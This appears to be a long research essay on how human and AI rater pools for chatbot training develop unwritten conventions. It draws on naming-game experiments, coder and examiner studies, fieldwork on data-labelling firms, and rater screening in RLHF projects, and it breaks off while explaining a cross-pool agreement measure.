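The researchers recruited 1,480 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and created a series of 1,500 odd shapes that changed gradually from one to the next. In each round, a "speaker" and a "hearer" saw the same three shapes. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters for one of them, and the hearer had to identify the shape from the label. Both players earned 10 cents if the hearer chose correctly and lost 1 cent otherwise. No player ever saw the same shape twice, so a label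 was only worth reusing if it covered a range of similar shapes, which meant the players were in effect dividing the series into categories.

The experiment included 80 pairs and 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups' vocabularies as the number of labels both groups used divided by the number either group used. Two groups that each use three labels and share two of them have four labels between them, so their overlap is 50%. The average overlap was 6% between pairs and 50% between groups of 50. The larger groups also divided the series in similar places. When pairs played extra rounds, the differences between them only became more entrenched.

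A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred independently to many participants, while most of the nearly 5,000 labels occurred to hardly anyone. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that a label reaches a tipping point and spreads through the group once 25% of members have introduced it independently.

An example with invented figures shows why group size matters. Suppose 40% of people would think of "crab" for a certain shape and 5% would think of "sumo". In a pair, each person is half the group, so a label reaches 25% of the group if either person thinks of it. The chance is 1 − 0.6² = 64% for "crab" and 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% for "sumo". Because there are thousands of other rare labels, many pairs will end up using a rare one. In a group of 50, at least 13 people must think of the label. The chance of that is about 99% for "crab" and less than one in a million for "sumo".

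This finding counts against the idea that each pool develops a meaning of its own. A pool of several hundred raters who mix freely might settle on whatever reading of "complete" most of them brought to the job. If the raters resemble the users, that reading could be close to what users mean. Two large pools working for different companies might also reach similar readings. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that large networks could make content moderation and other crowdsourced classification more consistent.

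But they also found a way to override the effect. In six further groups of 24, they trained 37% of the members to push rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that most groups called "crab". "Crab" came up in all six groups, but none adopted it. These groups also resembled one another more than ordinary groups of 24 did, with an overlap of 58% compared with 35%.

Team leads, auditors and writers of gold items often form such a minority in rating projects, so a large pool may well adopt an unusual reading that they share. A pool's size probably protects it much less against a convention its leaders already hold than against one that arises by accident. If one vendor trains the leads of two pools, the pools could agree closely with each other while both differ from the public, and anyone comparing them could mistake the convention for the ordinary meaning.

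### Populations of language models

Groups of language models, which now do some of the rating, can form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play a version of the naming game. In each round, two of the 24 copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed its last five rounds but didn't mention a wider group. The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model played only with copies of itself.

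Every model's population settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also converged. Some letters won far more often than others, and this wasn't always because individual copies of a model preferred them.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias most closely in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so testing a single copy without a history would not have revealed the bias. By the third round, copies chose M 56.3% of the time. The increase came from how the model responded to mixed experience. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. As the game continued, copies met M more often, which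 strengthened the bias.

The populations also varied in how large a determined minority had to be to overturn a convention. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. For the models, it ranged from 2%, in a Llama 3 population that had settled on its weaker letter, to 67%, in a Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without such a minority.

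Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results can't be distinguished from recall of training data. The naming game is well known, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of it and reproduced the expected outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that knowing the game isn't enough to produce convergence, because each copy still has to adapt to the letters it encounters. It adds that a model can recognise a game and still take its prompt literally, and that in related cooperation games models often behave differently from the people in published experiments.

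The reply seems right about the collective bias. Recall of published accounts of the naming game could explain why the models end up agreeing, but those accounts give no reason to favour M over Q. The objection is stronger against the broader claim that convention-forming arose independently in the models.

For AI judges, the dispute matters less than whether the judges interact. A model that scores each answer in a fresh session, with no record of other judges' verdicts, cannot coordinate with them. Copies of it will agree because they are the same model, and any bias they share was there from the start. The experiment is more relevant to systems in which several AI judges discuss an answer or see one another's past scores. Testing each judge alone in such a system could miss a bias that develops in the group.

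### How far the games resemble rating work

These experiments all study names or labels, and in most of them one name would do as well as another, so nobody is wrong to call a silhouette "the ice skater". In rating work, a word like "complete" already has a meaning when the rater starts, and a convention has to displace it. The trials in which the odd label "sumo" replaced the more natural "crab" come closest to this, but the players lost nothing by the change, and nobody outside the game depended on their choice. None of the studies gave outsiders and a trained group the same written criteria and compared their judgements.

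The experimental conditions also favour fast learning. In the tangram and office experiments people talked freely, and in the naming games they learned after every round whether they had matched. Many raters work alone and only occasionally see a colleague's verdict, so a convention should spread more slowly among them. They may also have more time to develop one, because a rating project can last for months, while the experiments took about an hour.

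The experiments may understate the risk in one respect. With tangrams and office pictures, a code had to lead the listener to the right card. Both players found out if it failed, which kept their private words tied to something outside the conversation. A rater pool often has no such test. For example, 40 raters can agree that an answer needs a closing caveat and never see a result that would show them if they were wrong.

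The largest gap in these experiments is the absence of authority. Participants were equals, or nearly so, and no supervisor marked their choice of words, whereas raters have their work checked by auditors and against gold items. The "sumo" trials suggest that a trained minority can spread an unusual label, but its members had no power to correct anyone or send work back. Evidence on the effects of authority has to come from projects in which supervisors train coders and correct their work.

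## Field studies of coders and examiners learning unwritten rules

Social scientists were training coders and correcting their work long before chatbots existed. A survey researcher might ask thousands of people an open question, then hire coders to sort the replies into categories by following written instructions. Examination boards similarly train teachers to mark essays against a scale. In both settings, someone with authority decides which judgements are right, and a few researchers have recorded how coders and examiners work under those conditions.

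### Coders who already knew the clinic

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a project on how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students read the clinic's case folders and filled in a coding sheet for each one. Garfinkel studied how they followed the coding instructions and found that they kept relying on what they already knew about how the clinic worked.

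A folder might contain notes from a first interview and nothing after it. A coder who knows that staff rarely write anything down when an applicant stops coming will record a withdrawal, while one who doesn't might record a rejection. *Ethnomethodology* (2017), an encyclopedia entry on the school of sociology that Garfinkel founded, reports his finding that coders' decisions often require "ad hoc considerations" that the instructions don't mention.

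This made the project partly circular, because the folders were supposed to show how the clinic worked, but the coders needed some idea of how it worked to read them. Two coders with the same idea would agree, and their agreement would make the folders seem clear. Garfinkel didn't think better instructions could solve this. He compared complaining about such background knowledge to complaining that a building's walls block the view of what holds up the roof. He was making a general point about rules, but his evidence comes from a single clinic, and he didn't measure how differently a stranger to the clinic would have coded the same folders.

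### What coders learn in training

Garfinkel's coders used knowledge of the institution they were studying. Coders can also pick up unwritten rules from the person who trains them. The closest study of this comes from the Netherlands. In *Codeertraining* ("coder training"), Bernts and Hak (1993) presented five transcript extracts of conversations between a researcher and two coders learning to code replies to open-ended questions.

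Bernts and Hak saw signs that coders in training were learning working rules that the coding instructions neither contained nor justified, a process they called practical socialisation. Researchers usually assume that training raises agreement because coders come to understand the coding scheme and the theory behind it, but some of the rise might be an artifact of the training sessions that doesn't reflect a better grasp of the replies.

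An invented survey shows the difference. It asks people what they like about their neighbourhood, and coders must give each reply one code for the main reason. A resident writes, "It's peaceful, and the neighbours look out for each other." One coder chooses "quiet" and the other "social contact". The researcher might explain that the survey is about mutual help, so any mention of neighbours helping each other belongs under "social contact". The coders learn something about the scheme from this explanation, which ought to go into the instructions. Or the researcher, with hundreds of replies left to code, might say, "When in doubt, take whatever comes first," which would settle the disagreement just as well without explaining the scheme.

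Suppose two coders initially disagree on 50 of 200 replies, so their agreement is 75%. In 30 of those 50, the reply gives a main reason and a secondary one, and the coders pick different reasons. Once both follow the "whatever comes first" rule, they agree on all 30, which raises their agreement to 90%. But if the main reason comes first in only half of these replies, both coders now get 15 right and 15 wrong. Half of their codes were also right before the rule, because one of the two coders was right on each reply. The rule has therefore raised agreement without improving accuracy. The project also can no longer use those disagreements to find replies that need a second look.

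The researcher in this example needs a decision, and the coders reasonably assume that whoever designed the scheme knows how to apply it. None of them is careless or dishonest. A team lead who settles a dispute over whether an answer is "complete" is in the same position as the researcher.

One researcher and two coders are a very small sample, and a handful of extracts can't show how much of the agreement came from unwritten rules. Measuring that would require at least one more equally able coder working only from the written instructions. Bernts and Hak urged researchers to control training more strictly, but few others have done so. Olszewski, Macey and Lindstrom (2006), in *The practical work of an ethnomethodological inquiry*, still found a "stark lack of discussion" of the incongruities that arise when people code.

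Coders can also reach an agreement target without learning any rule. The sociologist Julius Roth's 1966 essay on "hired hand research" includes an account from a project in which coders worked through transcripts of patients' interactions. The project checked reliability every two months. The coders thought the categories arbitrary and came to loathe the checks, so on checking days they conspired to produce a coefficient of 0.70 and keep the research going. This kind of collusion would probably harm a reward model less than a shared rule would, because the coders' errors on ordinary days would still be erratic and would largely cancel out.

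### Krippendorff's conditions

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised the alpha coefficient, sets strict conditions for counting agreement between coders as evidence. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, he requires coders to work independently, without discussing the task, and to use the same written instructions "and only these". Other people with similar qualifications should be able to replace the coders. He warns that agreement will be "deceptively higher" if coders discuss how to interpret the instructions, settle their doubts by consensus, or receive thorough training that nobody has documented.

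Krippendorff reasons from three properties of coding. Coding is stable if a coder who sees the same document again codes it the same way. It is replicable if different coders, working separately from the same instructions, produce the same codes. It is accurate if the codes match a trusted standard. Krippendorff prefers to measure replicability because trusted standards are rarely available. Ana and Ben's coding would be stable but not replicable, because their rule about closing summaries is private.

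Group debriefings like those in the *PLLuM* project deliberately break these conditions, so agreement measured afterward doesn't show how much raters would agree using only the guidelines.

Many researchers learn a more relaxed approach. *Achieving Reliability*, a chapter in a coding textbook, tells them to keep inspecting disagreements between coders and refining their procedures until agreement is adequate. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) argue that the common version of this routine can produce "severely biased estimates". In that version, they say, researchers improve their coding practices until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, then resolve the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis.

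Repeated refinement is compatible with Krippendorff's conditions if each new rule goes into the instructions and new coders then test them. This would expose a rule that exists only in the team's memory, but not a bad rule that somebody has written down. If the neighbourhood survey's instructions told coders to take the first reason, new coders could apply the rule perfectly and still get half of the doubtful replies wrong. Judging whether a rule is good requires evidence about the replies themselves.

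### Examiners and the scale

Essay marking is closer to rating chatbot answers, because examiners judge quality and not just topic. Erdosy (2001) quotes an earlier researcher, Vaughan, who concluded that raters do not, "like computers", apply one fixed grid to every essay.

In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) asked four examiners to think aloud while they scored 24 texts. Lumley chose them from a pool of 65 for their experience and record of consistency. The Australian government used the test in deciding which asylum seekers already in the country could stay as skilled migrants. Examiners gave each text four scores from 0 to 5, for task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and organisation, and grammar.

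The examiners appeared to follow the scale closely, and 89% of their 3,747 comments during scoring referred to features that it explicitly mentions. But they had trouble with texts that the scale didn't fit. One task told candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and some explained why they deserved to win it. The first examiner gave two such texts the second-lowest score for fulfilling the task, although she called one "completely comprehensible" and thought her mark for the other "rather harsh". The second gave them a 2 and a 3. The third didn't object to the relevance of either text, and the fourth objected to only one.

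The test's organisers had anticipated this, so they had discussed relevance in training and given examiners notes that encouraged tolerance. The second examiner read aloud a note saying, in effect, that a text is fine if it has something to do with the topic, and then marked the text down for relevance anyway. The examiners had attended the same training sessions and still judged relevance differently, which counts against any simple view that training imposes shared rules.

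The examiners had more in common on points the scale left out. Three of the four remarked on missing linking words, such as conjunctions. The scale covers how well a candidate controls such words but not how to score a text that lacks them. One examiner said that a candidate's ideas flowed well from sentence to sentence, but complained that he should have joined them and wondered aloud where the absence of linking words "come[s] into it". Lumley suggests that examiners are drawn to things they can point to because they have to justify their scores. A missing "however" is easy to see, while much of what holds a text together is implicit. Raters in calibration sessions face the same pressure when they have to defend their choices to colleagues, and closing summaries and bullet points are just as easy to point to.

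The third examiner also penalized a text for being very short, although the scale had no criterion for the quantity of ideas. The text seemed to match the description for a 4. "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four", she said, but she later added that a 4 should have more in it. She looked for somewhere to take marks off and finally lowered the presentation score for "a couple of spelling errors". Someone reading the scores later would conclude that the candidate was weak at spelling and would not know that the examiner had objected to the text's length.

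The examiners also had some private vocabulary. One reassured herself that a text wasn't "one of those 'springtime in Koreas'", a phrase from the project's notes that apparently referred to answers candidates had memorised. A newcomer would have needed an explanation, as with the nicknames that pairs invented for tangrams.

Lumley concludes that examiners form an impression of a text first and use the scale largely to justify it. Brian Huot had worried that marking schemes might reduce reading to "negotiated principles" and sacrifice a true rating for a reliable one, but he was reassured by how varied examiners' reactions to essays were. Lumley thinks Huot's original worry was closer to the truth, though he doubts that a "true" rating exists.

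The findings should be discounted somewhat. The texts came from a group whose original scores did not fit the test's statistical model, so they were more awkward than ordinary scripts. People may also mark differently when they have to talk while they do it. And all four examiners had taught English for at least ten years, so their taste for linking words could come from teaching rather than from this pool of examiners.

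Knowing whether training makes markers better, and not just more alike, requires an outside standard. According to Lumley, Sara Weigle found in 1994 that training made essay raters more reliable. She attributed this to a better shared understanding of the scale's terms, though "a host of other factors" seemed to be involved. In research on staff appraisal, John Bernardin and Earl Pence (1980) taught student raters to avoid common errors, such as giving everybody high marks. The trained students made fewer of those errors than untrained ones, but their ratings were less accurate. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had replaced one set of habits with another. They tracked rating errors, not agreement, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about calibration.

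### Teaching a program to mark

Human marks became training data long before RLHF. In the 1960s Ellis Page developed Project Essay Grade, a computer program for scoring essays. It couldn't follow an argument, so Page had it measure simple features such as essay length and the number of commas. He then used regression to find the weights for these features that best predicted the marks human judges had given. He called the features "proxes" because they approximated qualities he couldn't measure directly.

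A reward model has the same goal but learns its own features instead of receiving a list. If a program like Page's had been fitted to marks from Lumley's examiners, it could have rewarded length and linking words, which are easy to count, simply because they helped predict the scores. But a large weight on length wouldn't prove that the examiners had an unwritten rule about it, since better writers may also write more in the time allowed.

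### When an unwritten rule is expertise

Some unwritten rules are good judgement that nobody wrote into the guidelines. Garfinkel's coders could hardly have understood the folders without knowing the clinic. The Australian test asked for at least 100 words in one task and 150 in the other. A very short text gives an examiner little evidence of how well its author writes, so marking it down may well have been sensible, even if the scale had no criterion for length.

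Specialists judge differently from ordinary readers, so a disagreement between the two isn't enough to show that the specialists share an in-group convention. Suppose raters with medical training fail an answer about painkillers because it omits a dangerous interaction with blood thinners, though most users would have passed it. The right comparison is with doctors outside the group who work from the same guidelines, and they would probably fail it too.

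Users' reactions to a rater's explanation also help show whether a rule has a point. Many users who accepted the painkiller answer would change their minds once they heard about the interaction. Raters who insist that an answer about boiling eggs include advice to consult a professional would find it harder to persuade them. But a confident rater may talk users into a pointless rule, so the project should compare the judgements of users who hear the explanation with some measure of results.

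For a chatbot, that could mean checking whether people who receive the answers that only insiders reject later make mistakes or have to ask again. For a language test, it could mean checking whether candidates who use few linking words have more trouble making themselves understood in daily life. If they don't, examiners who mark them down for it are probably enforcing a habit of their profession. A second panel of English teachers might share that habit, so results outside the examination room are a stronger test than a comparison of two panels.

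Records of when a rule appeared would also help show whether it reflects expertise. If a team starts rejecting answers that lack a closing caveat the week a new lead takes over, and stops when that lead leaves, the team was probably following the lead's preference, because a rule based on expertise should persist after a change of supervisor.

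## How data-labelling for AI is organised, and what workers and developers report

Commercial data-labelling teams usually follow the client's preferences. The client writes instructions and either hires an outsourcing firm or posts the work on an online platform. Most labellers never meet the client, and many don't know what it is building. Researchers have studied this work closely at firms that label images, search results and social media posts. They have had much less access to projects in which people rate chatbot answers, so some of their evidence applies to those projects only by analogy.

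### Who decides what a label means

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two labelling companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

On one project in Sofia, workers outlined damage to cars in photographs and graded its severity. The client had sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures, but workers still had to decide where a dent ended and how bad it was. A worker called Ali briefed the others, answered their questions on a Slack channel and reviewed their pictures every day. When their labels differed, he called them into the office. Eva, the company's founder, valued these "alignment meetings" and spoke of "the standardization of everyone's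 understanding".

Ali didn't know what the client planned to do with the pictures. Eva believed they were for an app used to report damage to insurers. Ali could make everyone grade a scratch the same way, but he had no way to check whether an insurer would grade it like that.

In Buenos Aires, a difficult question went from the worker to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality analysts and finally the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along." She may have misread the instructions, which were apparently clear, but the team would have learned the client's interpretation in the same way even if the text didn't support it.

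Workers considered what the client would want even when they could choose the categories themselves. A prospective client gave the Buenos Aires team that choice when asking them to count the vehicles at a petrol station. They began with five categories, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own category. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, a quality analyst. In Lewis's terms, the client's presumed wishes made one option stand out to the team.

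When Miceli and colleagues asked people what quality meant, most gave some version of "doing what the client expects". That is often sensible, because the client knows what the product needs, and workers found their jobs easier with clear instructions and few categories. But a client's approval doesn't show that the product's users would accept the label.

The Sofia company also sorted faces in personal photographs by sex, age and seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Afroamerican". Ali said nobody had asked him any questions about this project. When a researcher doubted that anyone could tell from a picture whether a person was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and replied, "Everything is clear!" He resembles the people in Burge's imagined society, who think theirs is the only possible language. Many of the Sofia workers spoke limited English, though,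 and the interviews were in English, so they may have had doubts they couldn't easily express.

### What the instructions say and what workers infer

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extends this research to three platforms that recruit workers in Venezuela. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. The Buenos Aires company and Eva appear in both studies, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

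Some of the documents gave ordinary phrases new meanings. One social media company asked workers whether posts were "building awareness", by which it meant giving information about a brand or product. A post that called a restaurant great for karaoke counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not. Most people would probably associate the phrase with a disease or a good cause. Because the company had put its definition in writing, the phrase was a technical term rather than an in-group convention.

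The written instructions were less clear about what counted as "hateful". Gonzalo, who labelled social media posts, said they gave basic examples of hate speech, but the posts he saw were rarely so basic. He had to decide for himself, and clients rejected his work if they disagreed. He said "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful, although a Latino would interpret it differently. A rule that workers learn only from rejections could be an in-group convention. But this is one worker's impression of what clients wanted, and it partly reflects a difference between American clients and Latin American workers that existed before the work began.

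Workers had strong reasons to adopt whatever rule they could infer. One client told them in a document, "We value your individual opinion," but warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would lose the work and the pay. Workers told the researchers in March 2021 that the Venezuelan minimum wage was about $1 a month, while the platforms paid them around $20 a week on average. These workers could lose their main income for disagreeing with a client, whereas the matching game assumed a bonus for agreeing with a colleague.

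One platform also put new recruits through an unpaid week-long "boot camp". Cecilia, who attended one, said the trainers told her to "think like a machine and not like a human". They explained that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving vehicle could learn the mistake and crash into a police car.

### How rules multiply and examples spread

The journalist Josh Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators for *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. He also signed up to do the work himself on Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. His first task was to label clothing in social media photos. In the introductory manual, he read that he should label real items that real people could wear.

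The qualification test began with a picture of a magazine that contained photos of women in dresses. Dzieza answered that the dresses were not real clothing, because nobody can wear a photograph, but the test counted them as real. The next picture showed a woman taking a selfie in a mirror, and the reflection of her blouse also counted as real clothing. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions had grown to 43 pages. He had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armour.

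The rule about mirrors was meant to keep the labels consistent. An image-recognition model has only pixels to work with, and a reflected shirt's pixels look like those of any other shirt, so labelling other shirts but not reflected ones would give the model contradictory examples. According to a former Scale employee, the rules accumulate as engineers start with simple ones, get a thousand images back, notice a problem and begin to argue.

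Once someone adds a rule to the 43-page manual, it becomes a technical definition. Until then, only people who have failed the test or asked a colleague know the rule, and an outsider with the same manual will make Dzieza's mistake. His experience is at best a rough test of this, because he admits to skimming the manual. Clients can also list cases more easily for clothing than for "complete" or "helpful", so more rulings may stay unwritten in chatbot projects.

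Workers can also pick up unintended habits from the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the test items after reading a few examples. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' items. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' items followed the pattern.

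In some datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Quoref tests whether a program can work out who or what a passage refers to. About 36% of its examples and about 59% of the workers' questions used the form "What is the name".

These patterns might simply be the natural way to ask such questions. Parmar and colleagues argue against this explanation because datasets for similar tasks had different patterns, which matched their own instructions. They also ran a small experiment in which ten people wrote questions from instructions with and without examples:

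| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" in questions about duration | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" in questions about references | 32% | 8% |

The patterns also affected the models. After training only on questions that followed the pattern, smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions that followed it and 42.2 on those that didn't. The gap was narrower for larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.0.

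Copying examples isn't a convention in the strict sense, because an outsider who read the same examples would probably copy them too. Comparing two pools of raters with identical instructions could therefore miss the copying, and finding it would take a third group who had never seen the examples. If every sample answer in a rating guide ended with a summary, for instance, raters might conclude that good answers need one. This example goes beyond the evidence, because the crowdworkers in these 14 projects were writing questions, not judging answers.

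### What workers tell one another

*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) found that workers on crowdsourcing platforms collaborate, although the clients who post work often assume that each worker decides alone. The study covered four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's internal equivalent, and drew on 1,364 survey responses and 118 interviews in India.

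They also posted a simple task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through online forums and 36.0% through a search of the site. Most sudden rises in traffic came after someone had mentioned the task on a forum. These figures show that workers share news about tasks, but the task required no interpretation, so it couldn't show whether they also share ways of judging.

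The interviews provide better evidence of that. Fareed asked a childhood friend how to tag images and verify addresses in places he had never been. Kali asked her two sons to help her categorise "adult content" and search terms. Poonam and her husband Sanjay passed each other tasks. She took the language work, such as judging search queries, and he took the visual work.

Sharing like this breaks Krippendorff's rule that coders must work independently. If Poonam judges search queries under both accounts, the client sees two raters who agree and counts her opinion twice. Dzieza met a Kenyan who went further, running several accounts in several countries. He had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria and said he got high marks for quality.

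*The Communication Network Within the Crowd* describes a project by Wortman Vaughan, Gray and others in which more than 10,000 workers reported whom they communicated with. A large share appeared to work independently, while the rest formed an extensive network. An unwritten rule could spread quickly through the network without ever reaching the independent workers.

Workers in Venezuela also relied on each other because of language barriers. Two of the platforms supplied instructions only in English, which many workers read poorly, and the third used faulty machine translation. Experienced workers therefore wrote guides in Spanish, with translated definitions, their own explanations and advice on avoiding bans. One guide covers a hate speech task called "No Hatred". Its writer warns that it is based on personal experience and can't replace practice.

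Such a guide is a second set of guidelines that the client may never see. If its writer misunderstood "hateful", everyone who depends on it could make the same mistake, and the client would find that their labels agree. Miceli and Posada recruited their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups, so the interviews can't show how many workers use these guides. The researchers also didn't compare the labels of workers who used a guide with those of workers who didn't.

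In 2023, Dzieza found similar habits among workers in Kenya, some of whom were also training chatbots. Victor, who worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, used WhatsApp groups to announce good tasks and held video calls to show others how to do them. He called it "a culture we have developed of helping each other". The instructions for one of his tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably worked on ChatGPT.

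### How developers choose their raters

The way a developer recruits raters can also give a pool an unusual shared standard. The early RLHF projects looked for raters who agreed with their researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper on what raters' judgements are for, calls this approach "extension", because the raters extend the designers' judgement to more examples than the designers could label themselves.

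In the 2019 experiment in fine-tuning from human preferences, researchers explained the task to raters with written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defined its goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened candidates with a cutoff of 75% agreement and a writing test, in which the designers scored their responses to sensitive prompts.

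*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a project by Menick and colleagues that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. It also reports an agreement rate of 63% at Anthropic, which it describes as low. Such figures are hard to compare because some projects measure agreement between raters, others measure agreement with researchers, and the items vary in difficulty.

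*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford-led project that built cheap simulations of human feedback, gives the fullest description of a screening test. Five student researchers first labelled the same set of preference pairs. They kept 25 pairs on which most of them agreed and gave these to 34 applicants from Mechanical Turk. The 16 who matched the researchers more than 70% of the time were hired.

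A test like this keeps out people who don't read the answers. To beat 70% on 25 items, an applicant needs at least 18 matches, and someone who picks between two answers at random will manage that only about 2% of the time. But the test also screens for taste. Suppose half of the applicants share the researchers' taste and would match them on 80% of such items in the long run. The other half are just as careful but like different things, and would match on 65%. The first group will pass 89% of the time and the second 31%:

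0.89 / (0.89 + 0.31) ≈ 0.74

People who share the researchers' taste would then make up about three-quarters of the pool instead of half. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how much careful people disagree about the test items. Leaving out the pairs that divided the researchers probably makes the effect smaller, since taste likely matters most on those pairs.

The guidelines told raters to judge "based on your own preference", but the screening test had already favoured people whose preferences resembled those of five students. The raters who passed chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Many people share these tastes, so the screening may not have caused them. Comparing these choices with those of the 18 unsuccessful applicants would help to show whether it did.

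Dubois and colleagues also compared each rater's choices with GPT-4's during the work. One rater agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, so they stopped working with that person and deleted the labels. With two options, random clicking would produce about 50% agreement, and that is probably what happened. But a careful rater whose standards had nothing in common with GPT-4's would get the same score.

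Screening for agreement doesn't create an in-group convention as defined here, because the raters had their tastes before they joined. It can still affect a reward model in the same way, since raters in the pool agree closely and outsiders would choose differently. A project can correct a convention by changing how it trains raters, but it can correct a screening effect only by changing whom it hires or how much weight it gives each person's choices.

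Whether the screening is a fault depends on what the developer claims. A company that wants a chatbot to follow its own researchers' standards should hire people who can apply them. If it then describes the result as what users prefer, it needs evidence from users. The researchers may also disagree about those standards more than a pass mark suggests. According to Dzieza, an early OpenAI team working on summaries found that its researchers agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary was good.

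### Rating work on chatbots

Little has been published about chatbot raters because companies treat the work as confidential. The *PLLuM* and *Cheems* projects documented their debriefings and dispute procedures, but no published fieldwork appears to follow a pool of commercial chatbot raters through its meetings. We can therefore only infer that team leads settle the meaning of "helpful" as Ali settled the size of a dent, but the inference is reasonable because the outsourcing model and the pressure for consistency are much the same in both cases.

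Dzieza's article describes part of one such project, in which Anna, a rater in Texas, earned about $14 an hour working on Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. She chatted with it, chose the better of two replies and explained her choice in writing. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and check that Sparrow didn't give medical advice or present itself as human. She belonged to a Slack room of 1,500 people. The company had made some of her colleagues reviewers or Slack administrators, so some people who had learned the job as raters were now checking others' work.

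DeepMind's researchers met weekly to re-rate some of the data and discuss ambiguous cases. Four of them once debated whether Sparrow had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. Dzieza doesn't report how the conclusions of these meetings reached Anna and the others. An outsider could read the conclusions if the researchers wrote them into the guidelines, but if a reviewer passed them on in Slack, raters who joined later might know them only as corrections to their work.

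More recent accounts deal mostly with hiring, pay and training. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal into the "thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans" who train Google's AI. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces its opening, in which a recruiter approaches a technical writer in Texas in 2024 about a vaguely described writing job. Technical writers learn to value headings, lists and clear steps, so a pool with many of them might reward those features even without a calibration session, just as English teachers reward linking words.

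In 2025, an AI trainer wrote in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, that pay for the job had fallen in $5 steps to $25 an hour. That rate applied only for a set number of minutes, after which it fell to about $14 until the task timed out. Training for new projects was increasingly unpaid and could take hours. On many projects, the writer says, people had to accept the lower rate, prepare in their own time or hand in poor work.

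This arrangement penalises slow reading, so it should make easy cues more attractive, as effort did in the matching game. A rater can spot a closing summary in a second but may need ten minutes to find a missing fact. Nobody seems to have measured this effect among chatbot raters, but a company could do so by randomly varying the time limit and comparing the labels.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the subject, lists "annotator drift" (labels changing over time) among the common errors in preference data and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. These work well when one rater drifts from a fixed standard, but not when the whole pool has drifted and its senior members write the calibration tasks.

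AI judges can retain the habits of the human raters they replace. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from OpenAI models and designed them to resemble their human raters. The simulated raters matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%), and cost about a twenty-fifth as much. They also chose longer answers 64% of the time and answers with lists 63% of the time, close to the human figures. A developer who tunes an AI judge to agree with a particular pool of raters may preserve that pool's conventions after its members have left.

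## Comparisons of different rater pools judging the same items

To compare two rater pools, a researcher gives both the same items and written instructions, then checks how often raters agree with others in their own pool and how often they agree with raters in the other pool. If agreement is much higher within each pool than between the two, at least one pool has a standard that the other doesn't share.

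### Measuring agreement between pools

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a measure for this comparison called cross-kappa. It works like Cohen's kappa, but it compares each rater only with members of the other pool. For two pools, X and Y, the formula is:

κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

The observed disagreement, dₒ, comes from pairing every label that pool X gave an item with every label that pool Y gave the same item, and counting how often the two differ:

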